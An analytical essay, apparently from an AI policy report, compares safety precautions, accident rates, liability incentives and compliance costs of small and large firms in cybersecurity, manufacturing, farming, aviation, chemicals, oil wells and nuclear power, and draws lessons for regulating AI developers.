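Nobody has recorded AI incidents evenly enough to compare small developers with large ones. Other industries have better records, covering thousands of firms, and in most of these industries small firms take fewer precautions than large ones. Whether small firms also do more harm for their size depends on the industry and on how researchers measure size, such as by revenue, workers or flights.

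### Security budgets

Cybersecurity resembles AI safety in that specialists test systems, watch for attacks and respond to them. IANS Research's *How Do You Compare?* (2025) reports a survey of chief information security officers. More than 860 answered, and 363 of them worked at companies with less than $1 billion of revenue.

| Average in the IANS survey | Revenue under $50 million | Revenue of $600 million to $1 billion |
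|---|---|---|
| Security budget | $600,000 | $5 million |
| Share of revenue | Over 2% | About 0.6% |
| Share of IT spending | 26.1% | 11.6% |
| Security staff per 100 employees | 1.5 | 0.9 |

These averages imply typical revenue of roughly $30 million in the first group and $830 million in the second. The second group therefore has about 28 times the revenue but only about 8 times the security budget. If spending rises smoothly in between, doubling a company's revenue raises its security budget by about 55%. Fixed security costs would produce this pattern if small companies paid them instead of skipping the work.

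The small companies' $600,000 happens to equal the earlier estimate for a minimal AI safety programme. So a company with $30 million of revenue can spend that much on a threat its managers take seriously.

But IANS surveyed only companies that had a security chief. In the smallest group, the security chief earns about $260,000 a year in cash, and probably few companies of that size would pay that much. Suppose one small company in 20 has a security chief and spends 2% of revenue on security, while the other 19 spend 0.2%. The average for all 20 is then 0.29%, less than half the larger companies' rate. With these numbers, small companies would spend a larger share of revenue than larger companies only if more than 22% of the small ones had a security chief.

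Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) reports almost no difference by size. Small organisations put 6.3% of their IT operating spending into security, midsize ones 7.1%, large ones 7.0% and very large ones 6.9%. But small companies may spend more of their revenue on IT. The IANS averages suggest that IT spending is about 7.7% of revenue in the smallest group and 5.2% in the largest. Multiplying these figures by Avasant's shares puts security at about 0.5% of revenue for small companies and 0.4% for larger ones. Combining two surveys with different size groups is crude, but the result suggests that most of the threefold gap in the IANS survey could come from who answered it.

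Neither survey measures spending per unit of risk. A hacked company also suffers much of the damage itself, which gives it a reason to pay for security even if nobody sues. A small AI developer whose model could harm strangers has less reason to pay for safety.

### Response plans and breaches

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers a random sample of 2,112 businesses, with or without a security chief. It excludes sole traders and businesses with no IT. Only 21% of micro businesses (one to nine employees) had a formal incident response plan, compared with 57% of medium businesses (50 to 249) and 76% of large ones (250 or more). The sample included only 155 large businesses, so the 76% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, far smaller than the 55-point gap between large and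 micro businesses.

Large businesses were nonetheless more likely to report a breach or attack. In the previous 12 months, 69% had noticed one, compared with 65% of medium, 46% of small and 42% of micro businesses. The share that had been victims of cyber crime rose from 17% of micro businesses to 48% of large ones. Large businesses have more employees who might open a fraudulent email and are probably better at noticing when one does, so these figures don't show that plans cause breaches. DSIT warns that its figures leave out attacks that nobody identified, and AI incident records have the same gap.

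Dividing by employees reverses the comparison. If breaches arrive at random and at a steady rate, a 42% chance of at least one implies an average of 0.54 a year, and a 69% chance implies 1.17. A large business would then have about twice as many breaches as a micro business, with at least 28 times as many employees. Real attacks come in clusters, so the true ratio of breaches could be higher. (Among businesses that suffered any cyber crime, the median was three and the mean was 19.)

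Going without a plan can also be a reasonable choice. Most businesses say their most disruptive breach cost them nothing. The costliest 5% of these breaches started at £4,000 for micro and small businesses and £10,000 for medium and large ones. A nine-person firm can handle most incidents of that size by phoning its IT supplier. Money matters too. One small health and social care business told DSIT's interviewers that it couldn't simply find "18 grand" for new computers.

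The 21% figure doesn't apply to small AI developers. Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, would count as a large business in this survey, and three quarters of large businesses have a plan. A micro business also usually puts only its own money and its customers' data at risk.

### Deaths at work

Studies of workplace deaths have a clear denominator, the number of workers exposed to the danger. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), from the research organisation RAND, covers 17,481 deaths that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigated between 1992 and 2001. OSHA generally doesn't investigate highway crashes or assaults, so the study leaves them out. RAND studied deaths rather than injuries because small firms are especially likely to fail to report minor injuries.

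In manufacturing, firms with fewer than 20 employees had about 7 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, and firms with 1,000 or more had 1.3. Small firms could have higher death rates because they neglect safety or because their sites are smaller. A small firm can have only small sites, while a large firm can have both large and small ones, so RAND separated the size of the site from the size of the firm.

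| Manufacturing deaths per 100,000 workers a year, by employees in the whole firm | Sites with 1–19 workers | Sites with 20–49 | Sites with 50–99 | Sites with 100–249 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 6.9 | | | |
| 20–49 | 33.1 | 2.3 | | |
| 50–99 | 25.8 | 5.9 | 2.5 | |
| 100–249 | 21.4 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 250–499 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 500–999 | 22.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 or more | 7.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

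In every row, the smallest sites have the highest death rate. Among these sites (the first column), the smallest firms have the lowest rate, slightly below that of the largest firms. The small sites of middle-sized firms (20 to 999 employees) together have a much higher rate, about 24 deaths per 100,000 workers. Other sectors except retail showed a similar pattern.

RAND's only explanation, for which it had no direct evidence, was that an owner who works on site may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager does. A firm with thousands of employees presumably makes up for the owner's absence with safety specialists, which a firm with 60 employees and four workshops may not have.

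The very high rates in the first column may be partly due to errors. For each death, inspectors recorded the site and firm sizes the company gave them, while the number of workers in each group came from the Census Bureau. Few people work at the small sites of middle-sized firms, so putting a few deaths in the wrong group would change the rate there a lot. Firms with 20 to 49 employees had 80 deaths at their smallest sites. If 40 of those belonged to firms with fewer than 20 employees, the rate of 33.1 would fall by half, while the rate for the smallest firms would barely change.

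RAND's second analysis avoids this mismatch by taking all the sizes from inspection records. It covered the more hazardous manufacturing industries from 1984 to 1995 and adjusted for unions and for location outside a metropolitan area. Small sites were again the most dangerous. Among sites of the same size, risk rose with firm size, then fell at firms with 1,000 or more employees. Many of the differences between firm sizes could have been due to chance, but the smallest firms were safer than the largest by a statistically significant margin.

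The type of work also matters. Logging is extremely dangerous, and most logging firms are tiny. Excluding logging lowers the death rate at manufacturing firms with fewer than 20 employees by more than half, to 3.3 per 100,000. Firms may also put their most dangerous processes in small workplaces, which could explain some of the remaining difference between sites.

A factory's workers are roughly comparable to a chatbot's users, so these death rates are relevant to harms that grow with use, but much less relevant to catastrophes. The closest AI counterpart to a small site may be a small AI unit inside a larger company, such as xAI within SpaceX. RAND's results are a good reason to record the size of both the unit and its parent, though they don't show that such units are dangerous.

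### What small businesses and farms do about safety

Sinclair and Cunningham (2014), in *Safety activities in small businesses*, looked at precautions rather than deaths, using a 2002 telephone survey of 722 American firms with fewer than 250 employees. Owners or managers reported on six activities, such as periodic inspections, written safety rules and a safety committee. Firms with one to nine employees averaged 2.0 of the six, those with 10 to 19 averaged 2.9, and those with 20 to 249 averaged 3.4.

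These counts are per firm and are not adjusted for risk or effort. A five-person firm with two activities has one for every 2.5 people, while a 100-person firm with 3.4 has one for every 29. Sinclair and Cunningham point out that a safety committee may not even be practical in a firm with fewer than five employees. These counts therefore make small firms look less careful than they are, as a long list of indicators can in a rating of AI companies.

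An OSHA inspection in the previous five years predicted the number of safety activities at a firm about as well as firm size did. Inspected firms averaged 3.4 activities and the others 2.2. The injury rate in a firm's industry was a weaker predictor, and the manager's opinion of the danger was the weakest of the four. The manager's age, education and experience made no detectable difference.

This survey can't establish that inspections bring small firms up to the level of larger ones. OSHA is more likely to inspect dangerous workplaces, which have other reasons to take precautions. About 35% of the firms reported an inspection, when Sinclair and Cunningham would have expected fewer than 10%, so many of the answers may be wrong. An earlier study, based on a 1983 survey, found that managers' concern about safety was the best predictor, and that firm size no longer mattered once such factors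 were taken into account.

In fresh produce, how widespread safety practices appear depends on whether one counts firms or output. The US Department of Agriculture surveyed fruit and vegetable growers in 2015 and 2016, before a new federal safety rule took effect. *Before Implementation of the Food Safety Modernization Act's Produce Rule* (Astill, Minor and colleagues, 2018) reports that larger growers had adopted more food safety practices, such as testing water and training workers. Because these growers also had most of the land, the practices covered a much larger share of acres than of growers. For example, if one farm of 910 acres tests its water and nine farms of 10 acres don't, only 10% of growers test their water, but they have 91% of the land.

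For produce, it is sensible to measure the share of acres covered by a precaution, since a farm can contaminate only what it grows. The equivalent for a chatbot's everyday harms would be the share of users whose developer takes the precaution. For catastrophic misuse, the share of capable models whose developer takes it matters more, since attackers can choose their model.

Spending shows the same pattern as security budgets. Growers with at least $5 million in annual sales who came under the rule spent about 16 times as much on the food safety practices in the survey as growers outside the rule. A grower outside it would therefore still spend a larger share of sales if it sold less than about $310,000 worth a year. Size wasn't the only influence, as growers who had outside audits spent 2 to 10 times as much as comparable growers without them. Auditors may have demanded the extra spending,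 or careful growers may have been the ones who sought audits. (The cost of complying with the new rule is a separate question.)

### Airline accidents

Airlines allow a better test of whether money affects safety, because accidents are hard to hide and the number of flights is known. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's profit margin in one year predicted its accidents per departure in the next. The analysis allowed for flight length, experience, foreign routes, harsh conditions in Alaska and changes over time.

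Rose found that airlines with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher tended to have about 7% fewer accidents, for example 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones. This makes it unlikely that good management explains both the profits and the safety, and more likely that a shortage of money leads to accidents.

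The effect seems to depend on the airline's size. When each airline was compared with itself, the same rise in profit margin went with about 19% fewer accidents at small airlines and 13% fewer at midsize ones, with no clear change at large ones. Accidents are so rare that these differences between groups could be due to chance. Less serious incidents are more common, and the differences between groups in incident rates were too large to be due to chance. Each extra percentage point of margin went with about 4% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones.

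Small size alone did not clearly raise accident rates. After the other adjustments, small and large airlines both had slightly higher accident rates than midsize ones, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Rose had to leave out commuter airlines, and even the smaller carriers in the study were among the larger firms in the industry.

If AI works the same way, regulators should worry more about a small developer running out of money than about one with a few hundred staff and patient investors. Rose suggests that small airlines may have more freedom to cut safety spending because federal inspectors watch the largest ones more closely. AI developers face much looser rules than airlines, so financial trouble could affect their precautions even more. Airlines also have a stronger commercial reason for caution, because the people at risk are their customers.

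Rose's incident data also show that voluntary reports can mislead. With other factors equal, airlines reported only 1 to 5% as many incidents on international flights as on domestic ones, although their accident rate was higher abroad. Rose suspects that many incidents outside the United States went unreported.

New competitors did not make flying noticeably more dangerous. After the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, nine of the airlines in the study began scheduled interstate service. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Rose also extended the 1955 to 1977 accident trend into later years. Actual accident rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to that trend or slightly below it. Models of AI races predict more danger as the number of competitors grows, but airlines had safety inspectors throughout, and being first mattered much less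 to them.

### Chemical accidents

A chemical plant can kill bystanders, which makes it a closer parallel to a dangerous AI model. Since the late 1990s, American plants that hold more than set quantities of toxic or flammable chemicals have had to report their accidents from the previous five years. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* reviews research on the first reports, which came from about 15,000 plants and covered 1994 to 2000. Accidents were less common at plants whose parent companies had higher sales, and more common where the parent had more debt relative to its equity.

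The result on sales supports the idea that small firms are less safe, whereas Rose found no clear effect of size. The result on debt fits Rose's findings about profits and the theory of judgment-proof firms. Both results are correlations, and large companies may simply own newer plants.

These data come closer than the others to measuring a unit of risk, because they include how hazardous each plant was. Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, explain that the hazard measure essentially compares a plant's stocks of regulated chemicals with the legal thresholds. It captures how much harm a plant could do, separately from how many people work there. For AI, the equivalent would be a score on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the hacking tests run by government institutes. The chemical measure is imperfect, because plants calculated their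 stocks differently and some that should have reported may not have.

Accident trends also seem to depend on who is harmed. Among 10,446 plants that filed reports in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005, accidents that injured employees or contractors became less common, but accidents with effects beyond the plant did not. Off-site accidents are presumably rarer, so a modest fall would be hard to detect. Companies may also have concentrated on protecting their own workers, whose injuries cost them money directly.

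## Natural experiments on liability and ownership

Large chemical companies may have fewer accidents because they have more to lose, or only because they own newer plants. Accident statistics alone can't show which explanation is right, but a natural experiment can help. In a natural experiment, something outside the firms' control, such as a new law, changes what some firms stand to lose but not others. If the two groups were alike before the change and differ afterwards, the change is the most likely cause. The best evidence of this kind on firm size comes from oil and gas wells in Texas.

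### A bond for Texas drillers

When a well runs dry, its operator should plug it, because an open well can pollute groundwater and leak methane. Plugging earns the operator nothing, and a company with few assets can go out of business and leave the state with an "orphan" well. In June 2001 Texas passed a law that made every operator post a bond, which guarantees money if the operator doesn't pay. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the firms selling these bonds set the price according to an operator's finances and safety record. Carelessness therefore began to cost small operators money before any accident happened.

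*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the way Texas phased in the rule. Operators renew their licences once a year in a month the state assigns, and each had to post its bond at its first renewal from March 2002 onwards. An operator with a March renewal needed a bond eleven months before one with a February renewal, though both faced the same oil price and the same inspectors. The paper's online appendix shows that operators with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases (sites they had the right to drill).

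The comparison by renewal month gives the cleanest result. Posting a bond cut output by about 5% at the smallest 80% of firms, while renewing a licence in other years had no clear effect. Many firms left the industry. The table shows the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left in each March-to-February year.

| Firms leaving the industry | Smallest fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Largest fifth |
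|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.5% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| 2002 (bond phased in) | 28.3% | 22.1% | 13.5% | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| 2003 | 8.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Some of the small firms that left in 2002 would probably have left soon anyway, since unusually few left the year after. The exits are also weak evidence about safety, because a fifth of Texas operators took in less than about $27,000 a year, and a flat licence fee might have driven many of them out too.

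The number of wells that departing firms abandoned is more informative. Among the smallest four fifths of firms, those that left the industry before the rule abandoned about 9 wells for every 100 leases they had operated, while those that left after posting a bond abandoned about 3. For the largest fifth, the rate fell from 1.7 to 1.0, a change well within the margin of error.

Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's summary shows a noticeable drop among small drillers and no meaningful change among large ones. This result is less secure because Boomhower compared the years before and after the law passed in June 2001 instead of using renewal months. Other changes in mid-2001 could have contributed, although the state's other new rules at the time were mostly procedural.

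Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by about two thirds relative to the number of active drilling rigs. When compared with Louisiana, where the Texas law didn't apply, the fall in blowouts shrinks to about half, while the effects on exits and abandoned wells stay much the same.

### Better operators or fewer bad ones

The bond could have reduced harm by improving how small operators work or by driving the worst of them out. Suppose careless operators hold a fifth of all leases and commit three violations a year per 100 leases, while careful operators hold the rest and commit one per 100. The average is 1.4. If the careless operators leave and careful ones take over their leases, the average falls to 1, a drop of 29%, even though no firm has changed its practices.

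Something like this happened in Texas. In the year of the phase-in, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest 60% of firms went to new operators, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For high-quality leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Boomhower found that most of the production small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that stopped was expensive and may have done more harm than good. According to the American Economic Association, the drillers with the worst records left the market.

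The fall in abandoned wells has a similar weakness as evidence of better behaviour. Operators that refused to post a bond had left by February 2003, so operators that left later had already satisfied whoever guaranteed their bonds. Still, the total number of wells that departing firms abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about 3, so the problem did not simply move to new owners, at least in the first few years.

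The study therefore shows that small drillers as a group did less damage once they had more to lose, as the judgment-proof model predicts. It is weaker evidence that individual small firms became more careful. Whether firms became more careful or left the industry hardly matters for groundwater, but it matters for competition, because a rule that works by removing small firms leaves fewer competitors.

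The bond did not end the problem. Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells in May 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). One reason may be that the bonds are too small. Texas set the amounts in the early 1990s, and they fall far short of the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well, according to Oil and Gas Watch.

### Selling old wells to small firms

Large companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, excluding the largest mergers. The most valuable quarter of wells tended to go to buyers larger than the seller, and the rest to smaller buyers.

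Five years after a sale, operators were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged an idle well than if it had never changed hands. The gap was widest for wells that went to small firms. A chart in NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) gives the approximate differences, measured against wells that a large firm kept:

| Original owner | Owner kept the well | Owner sold it to a small firm |
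|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 0 (baseline) | −9 points |
| Medium firm | −3 points | −9 points |
| Small firm | −4 points | −13 points |

Industry groups have an innocent explanation for these sales. A small firm with low overheads can run a well at a profit when a large company can't, so it has good reason to put off plugging it.

Environmental groups suspect that the sellers are escaping their obligations. Suppose plugging a well costs $50,000 and the bond is $7,500. A large company that intends to stay in business will have to pay the $50,000, while a small one that intends to walk away will lose only the bond. The well is worth $42,500 more to the small company, even if it runs the well no better. Both companies gain from a sale, and the public pays to plug the well or lives with the leak.

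The data show signs of both. Wells that changed hands were more likely to be producing, which fits the idea that their new operators had lower running costs, but they produced about as much overall as other wells. The gap in plugging also appears among wells that produce nothing. Low running costs are a weak explanation for leaving those wells unplugged, although an owner might keep an idle well in the hope of higher prices.

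The results by firm size don't perfectly fit the idea that firms sell wells to escape liability. If that were the whole explanation, sales from large firms to small ones should reduce plugging the most, because large firms have the most liability to escape. Those sales reduce plugging by about 9 points, but sales between small firms reduce it by about as much. Firms may be selling wells that are harder to plug in ways the records miss. Armitage told Resources for the Future that the study adjusts for each well's age, depth, output and other traits but doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of a sale. No law or lottery decided which wells were sold, so the study provides weaker evidence of causation than the Texas experiment.

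A bond that covered the full $50,000 would remove the reward for leaving a well unplugged and still allow sales to firms that run wells more cheaply. Some states are moving in this direction. Colorado now requires that a well be transferred with enough money to plug it, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported, and EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) describes a Utah rule that requires larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk. However, small firms pay more for a bond. Armitage sees no inefficiency in that if they are more likely to go bankrupt. But if they pay more because guarantors know too little about them, the requirement would also block useful sales.

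These sales complicate any comparison of large and small firms. When a large driller sells its worst wells, their problems count against the small buyer's record instead of its own, even though the large firm may have drilled the wells and earned most of the money from them. An AI company could do something similar by licensing its model to a poorly funded partner for the riskiest uses.

### Parent companies and subsidiaries

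A large company can also keep a risky plant but put it in a subsidiary with few assets. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up after insolvent subsidiaries. Courts in some regions already limited parents' liability in this way, so the decision gave new protection only to parents of plants elsewhere. This let Akey and Appel compare plants in different regions that had the same parent company.

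Over the next five years, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5 to 9% more toxic waste on land than other plants. Their production did not clearly increase, but they made 15 to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes. The extra pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries.

A rich parent company therefore makes a firm more careful only if courts can make the parent pay. If a court couldn't hold SpaceX liable for harm that Grok caused, SpaceX's wealth would give xAI little extra reason to be careful.

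### Nuclear plants under new owners

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to advanced AI than oil wells are, because a nuclear accident could be catastrophic. From the late 1990s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. Ownership also became more concentrated, and by 2012 three companies controlled a third of US nuclear capacity (Davis and Wolfram, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, 2012).

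Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money. Hausman compared these reactors with those that stayed with regulated utilities, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation.

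This is probably because a reactor earns nothing while idle. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, estimates the profit from each extra hour of operation at about $120,000, so a ten-day shutdown would cost the owner about $29 million. Under the old rules, customers bore much of that cost.

The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalysed the data on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in a short *Comment*. The safer conclusion is that neither analysis reports the sales making reactors less safe.

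Like the Texas study, the nuclear study indicates that owners take care to avoid losses they bear themselves. It is poor evidence about firm size because the sales changed the owners, the pricing rules and often the number of reactors per company at once. In a London School of Economics blog article, Hausman (2014) added that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly from the data and that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent one. The result also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, whereas an unsafe AI product may keep attracting users, as Grok did.

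### How far the analogy with AI goes

An orphan well is a fairly predictable problem. It stays in one place, state records usually name its last operator, and engineers know roughly what it costs to plug. Boomhower estimates the damage from leaving one open at about $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, though the estimate depends on strong assumptions. A bond could cover the full amount. Some everyday harms from AI are similar, such as bad legal advice that costs identifiable customers a modest sum.

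No bond could cover a catastrophe. The one in the earlier example of Firms A and B would cause $100 billion of damage, five times the most that Trout estimates commercial insurers could cover. To break even, a guarantor would also have to charge each firm at least $10 million a year, which is 20% of Firm B's revenue but 0.1% of Firm A's.

A partial bond could still reduce the risk. If the owners of the judgment-proof firm in the earlier example had to put up another $50 million in advance, they would raise their spending on care from $1.6 million to $2.3 million, and the chance of an accident would fall from 2% to 1%. That would still be ten times the risk at a firm able to pay for all the harm.

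"Small" also means something different in the two industries. Moonshot, with annual revenue of $300 million, would rank in the largest fifth of Texas operators, the group that hardly reacted to the bond. But a $100 billion catastrophe would be more than 300 times Moonshot's annual revenue, while the damage from an orphan well is about 4.5 times the annual revenue of the highest-earning operator in the smallest fifth. Relative to the harm it might cause, Moonshot is much poorer than those small drillers. If the ability to pay is what matters, the Texas results for small firms may also apply to AI developers that most people wouldn't consider small.

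The analogy with drilling is weakest for open-weight models. Texas can usually look up who last operated a leaking well, but a court might be unable to trace a misused copy of a model to its developer. When small drillers left Texas, firms with better records took over many of their leases, but if a small AI developer closed, nobody would have to take responsibility for the copies of its models.

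## Compliance costs and competition

Texas's bond requirement drove many small drillers out of the industry, and strict safety rules could do the same to small AI developers. A uniform rule usually burdens small firms more because much of the compliance cost is fixed. But for a company training a model near the frontier, published estimates of that cost are small compared with the cost of computing. Compliance costs are more likely to determine who can compete among firms that adapt existing models, since someone else has already paid for most of the computing.

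### One food safety rule for all farms

In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its Produce Rule for growers of fruit and vegetables that people eat raw. Growers have to train workers in hygiene, test water, clean equipment and keep records. The FDA expected the rule to cost American farms $368 million a year, more than half of it for worker training and hygiene. Bovay, Ferrier and Zhen (2018) combined the FDA's forecasts with census data in *Estimated Costs for Fruit and Vegetable Producers To Comply* to estimate the cost to farms of different sizes.

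| Annual produce sales | Average annual cost | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 to $250,000 | $5,560 | 6.8% |
| $250,000 to $500,000 | $21,136 | 6.0% |
| $500,000 to $700,000 | $24,360 | 4.2% |
| $700,000 to $1 million | $25,451 | 3.1% |
| $1 million to $1.6 million | $27,315 | 2.2% |
| $1.6 million to $3.45 million | $32,111 | 1.4% |
| Over $3.45 million | $37,115 | 0.3% |

Bovay and colleagues attribute the gap to fixed costs, such as the time needed to learn the rule and set up records. That explanation fits best from the second group upward. Dividing cost by its share of sales gives average sales of about $82,000 in the first group, $350,000 in the second and $11 million in the last. Between the first two groups, sales and cost both roughly quadruple. Between the second and the last, sales rise 32-fold while cost rises by only three quarters.

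Part of the largest farms' advantage comes from the estimates' assumption that compliance costs stay constant once a farm sells more than $3.45 million. If costs kept rising at the same rate as in the groups just below, the largest farms would pay about 0.6% of sales, which is still only a tenth of the share the smallest farms pay.

The estimates are also upper limits, because they assume that no farm took any of these precautions before the rule. They probably overstate the cost most for large growers, who had already adopted more of the practices, according to the Agriculture Department's survey. The true gap between large and small farms could therefore be wider than the table shows.

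A rule like this can even leave large farms better off than no rule at all. Based on the FDA's figures, the average cost is 1.56% of sales for farms that must comply in full. If prices rose by that much, the largest farms would gain about 1.2% of sales and the smallest would lose about 5.2%. For a small farm with a 10% profit margin, that loss is about half its profit. Prices might rise by more or less, depending on how readily shoppers switch to other products.

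### Compliance work across American firms

Evidence from one rule in one industry might not apply elsewhere, and a broader measure gives a different pattern. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the share of their wage bill that American firms spend on following government rules, and found that it is highest at medium-sized firms.

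"The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States" uses a government database that breaks occupations down into 19,636 tasks. A search of the task descriptions for words such as "regulation" and "statutes", followed by manual removal of false matches such as "codes" meaning computer code, left 829 tasks. Each has a weight of up to 1 for how closely it relates to regulation. Averaging the weights across an occupation's tasks gives the share of working time that goes to compliance, which is 34% for compliance officers. The paper then applies those shares to wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

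For example, suppose a firm has a wage bill of $10 million. It pays $300,000 to compliance officers and the rest to people who spend 1% of their time on compliance. The firm then spends about 4% of its wages on compliance.

The average firm spent 1.34% of wages on compliance by the narrowest definition and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax work. The share rises with headcount up to about 500 employees, where it is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The differences are modest in absolute terms, since the peak is a little over half a percentage point above the share at the smallest firms.

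The measure seems to track real regulation. When Congress restricted credit card fees in 2009, for instance, the compliance share rose sharply at card issuers and stayed flat at similar lenders. But the measure assumes that an engineer at a small firm does as much compliance work as one at a large firm. To check this, Trebbi and colleagues examined 14 million job advertisements and found that, within the same occupation, medium-sized firms also ask for the most compliance skills.

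Fixed costs can explain why the share falls above 500 employees. Large firms give more of their compliance work to specialists, who presumably do it faster. The specialists' share of that work almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.

The rise up to 500 employees needs another explanation. Small firms may have less to comply with, because many American rules exempt them, or they may ignore rules that do apply, because inspectors rarely visit. Trebbi and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing how spending on each task responded to new requirements and to changes in the number of regulatory staff at government agencies. Tasks that respond mainly to requirements accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. Spending on tasks that respond mainly to enforcement hardly varied with firm size. They concluded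 that exemptions matter and found no sign that weak enforcement plays a large part.

I would not rule out weak enforcement on this evidence.

A small firm that ignores a rule spends nothing on the tasks the rule requires, so it looks the same as an exempt firm in these data.

Small firms may also find compliance hard even when their measured spending is low. The measure leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, although these make up only 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys. It also leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, and the firms that never started because of that cost. These last two omissions matter more for competition because they concern newcomers.

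The two studies are compatible because Bovay and colleagues estimated what full compliance with one rule would cost, whereas Trebbi and colleagues measured what firms spend under thousands of rules, many with exemptions. If AI rules followed the general American pattern, a developer with 300 employees, like Moonshot, would be close to the peak because it would be too big for many exemptions but too small to spread the cost of specialists very far.

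### Concentration after Europe's privacy law

Rules can also help large firms by changing whom their customers choose. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union law that limits what companies may do with personal data. It became enforceable on May 25, 2018, and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue.

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors, and these vendors often receive visitors' data. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

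| Change from before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Market concentration, all types | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most market share. The increase in concentration didn't depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so the websites' own choices probably caused it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may see a large vendor as a smaller legal risk or as a better product.

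A bank choosing an AI model might reason the same way and pick the best-known developer, even if a smaller one complied with every rule. Exempting the smaller developer from those rules could make the bank even less likely to choose it, because the bank would have less assurance about the developer's model.

Most of the effect disappeared within about seven months, for unclear reasons. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting effect of the law. Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group to tell these explanations apart, because the law also covers foreign websites that serve Europeans. They therefore put more weight on the first week's change, three quarters of which happened within two days of the deadline. The effect lasted longest in advertising,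 the category that regulators examined most closely, which suggests that better enforcement might have made the effect last longer overall.

In *European privacy law and global markets for data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Neither result shows that customers paid more. Johnson and colleagues measured market shares rather than prices.

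### What AI rules would cost

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The nonprofit, which was arguing for stricter rules at the time, estimated the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models. These included risk evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system.

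For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed that five people would spend three months on internal evaluations, at a cost of €362,500. An outside evaluation would add about €101,000, and documentation and quality management would add €360,000. Larger models would need longer evaluations, but the paperwork would cost the same. The compliance costs below are the totals of these items.

| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of the total |
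|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The pattern resembles the one for farms. Investment rises 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost rises by about 70%.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for its next model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), citing Epoch AI, put the cost of training a model with 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. If that means €20 million to €90 million, the same compliance work would add 1% to 5%, instead of 0.42%.

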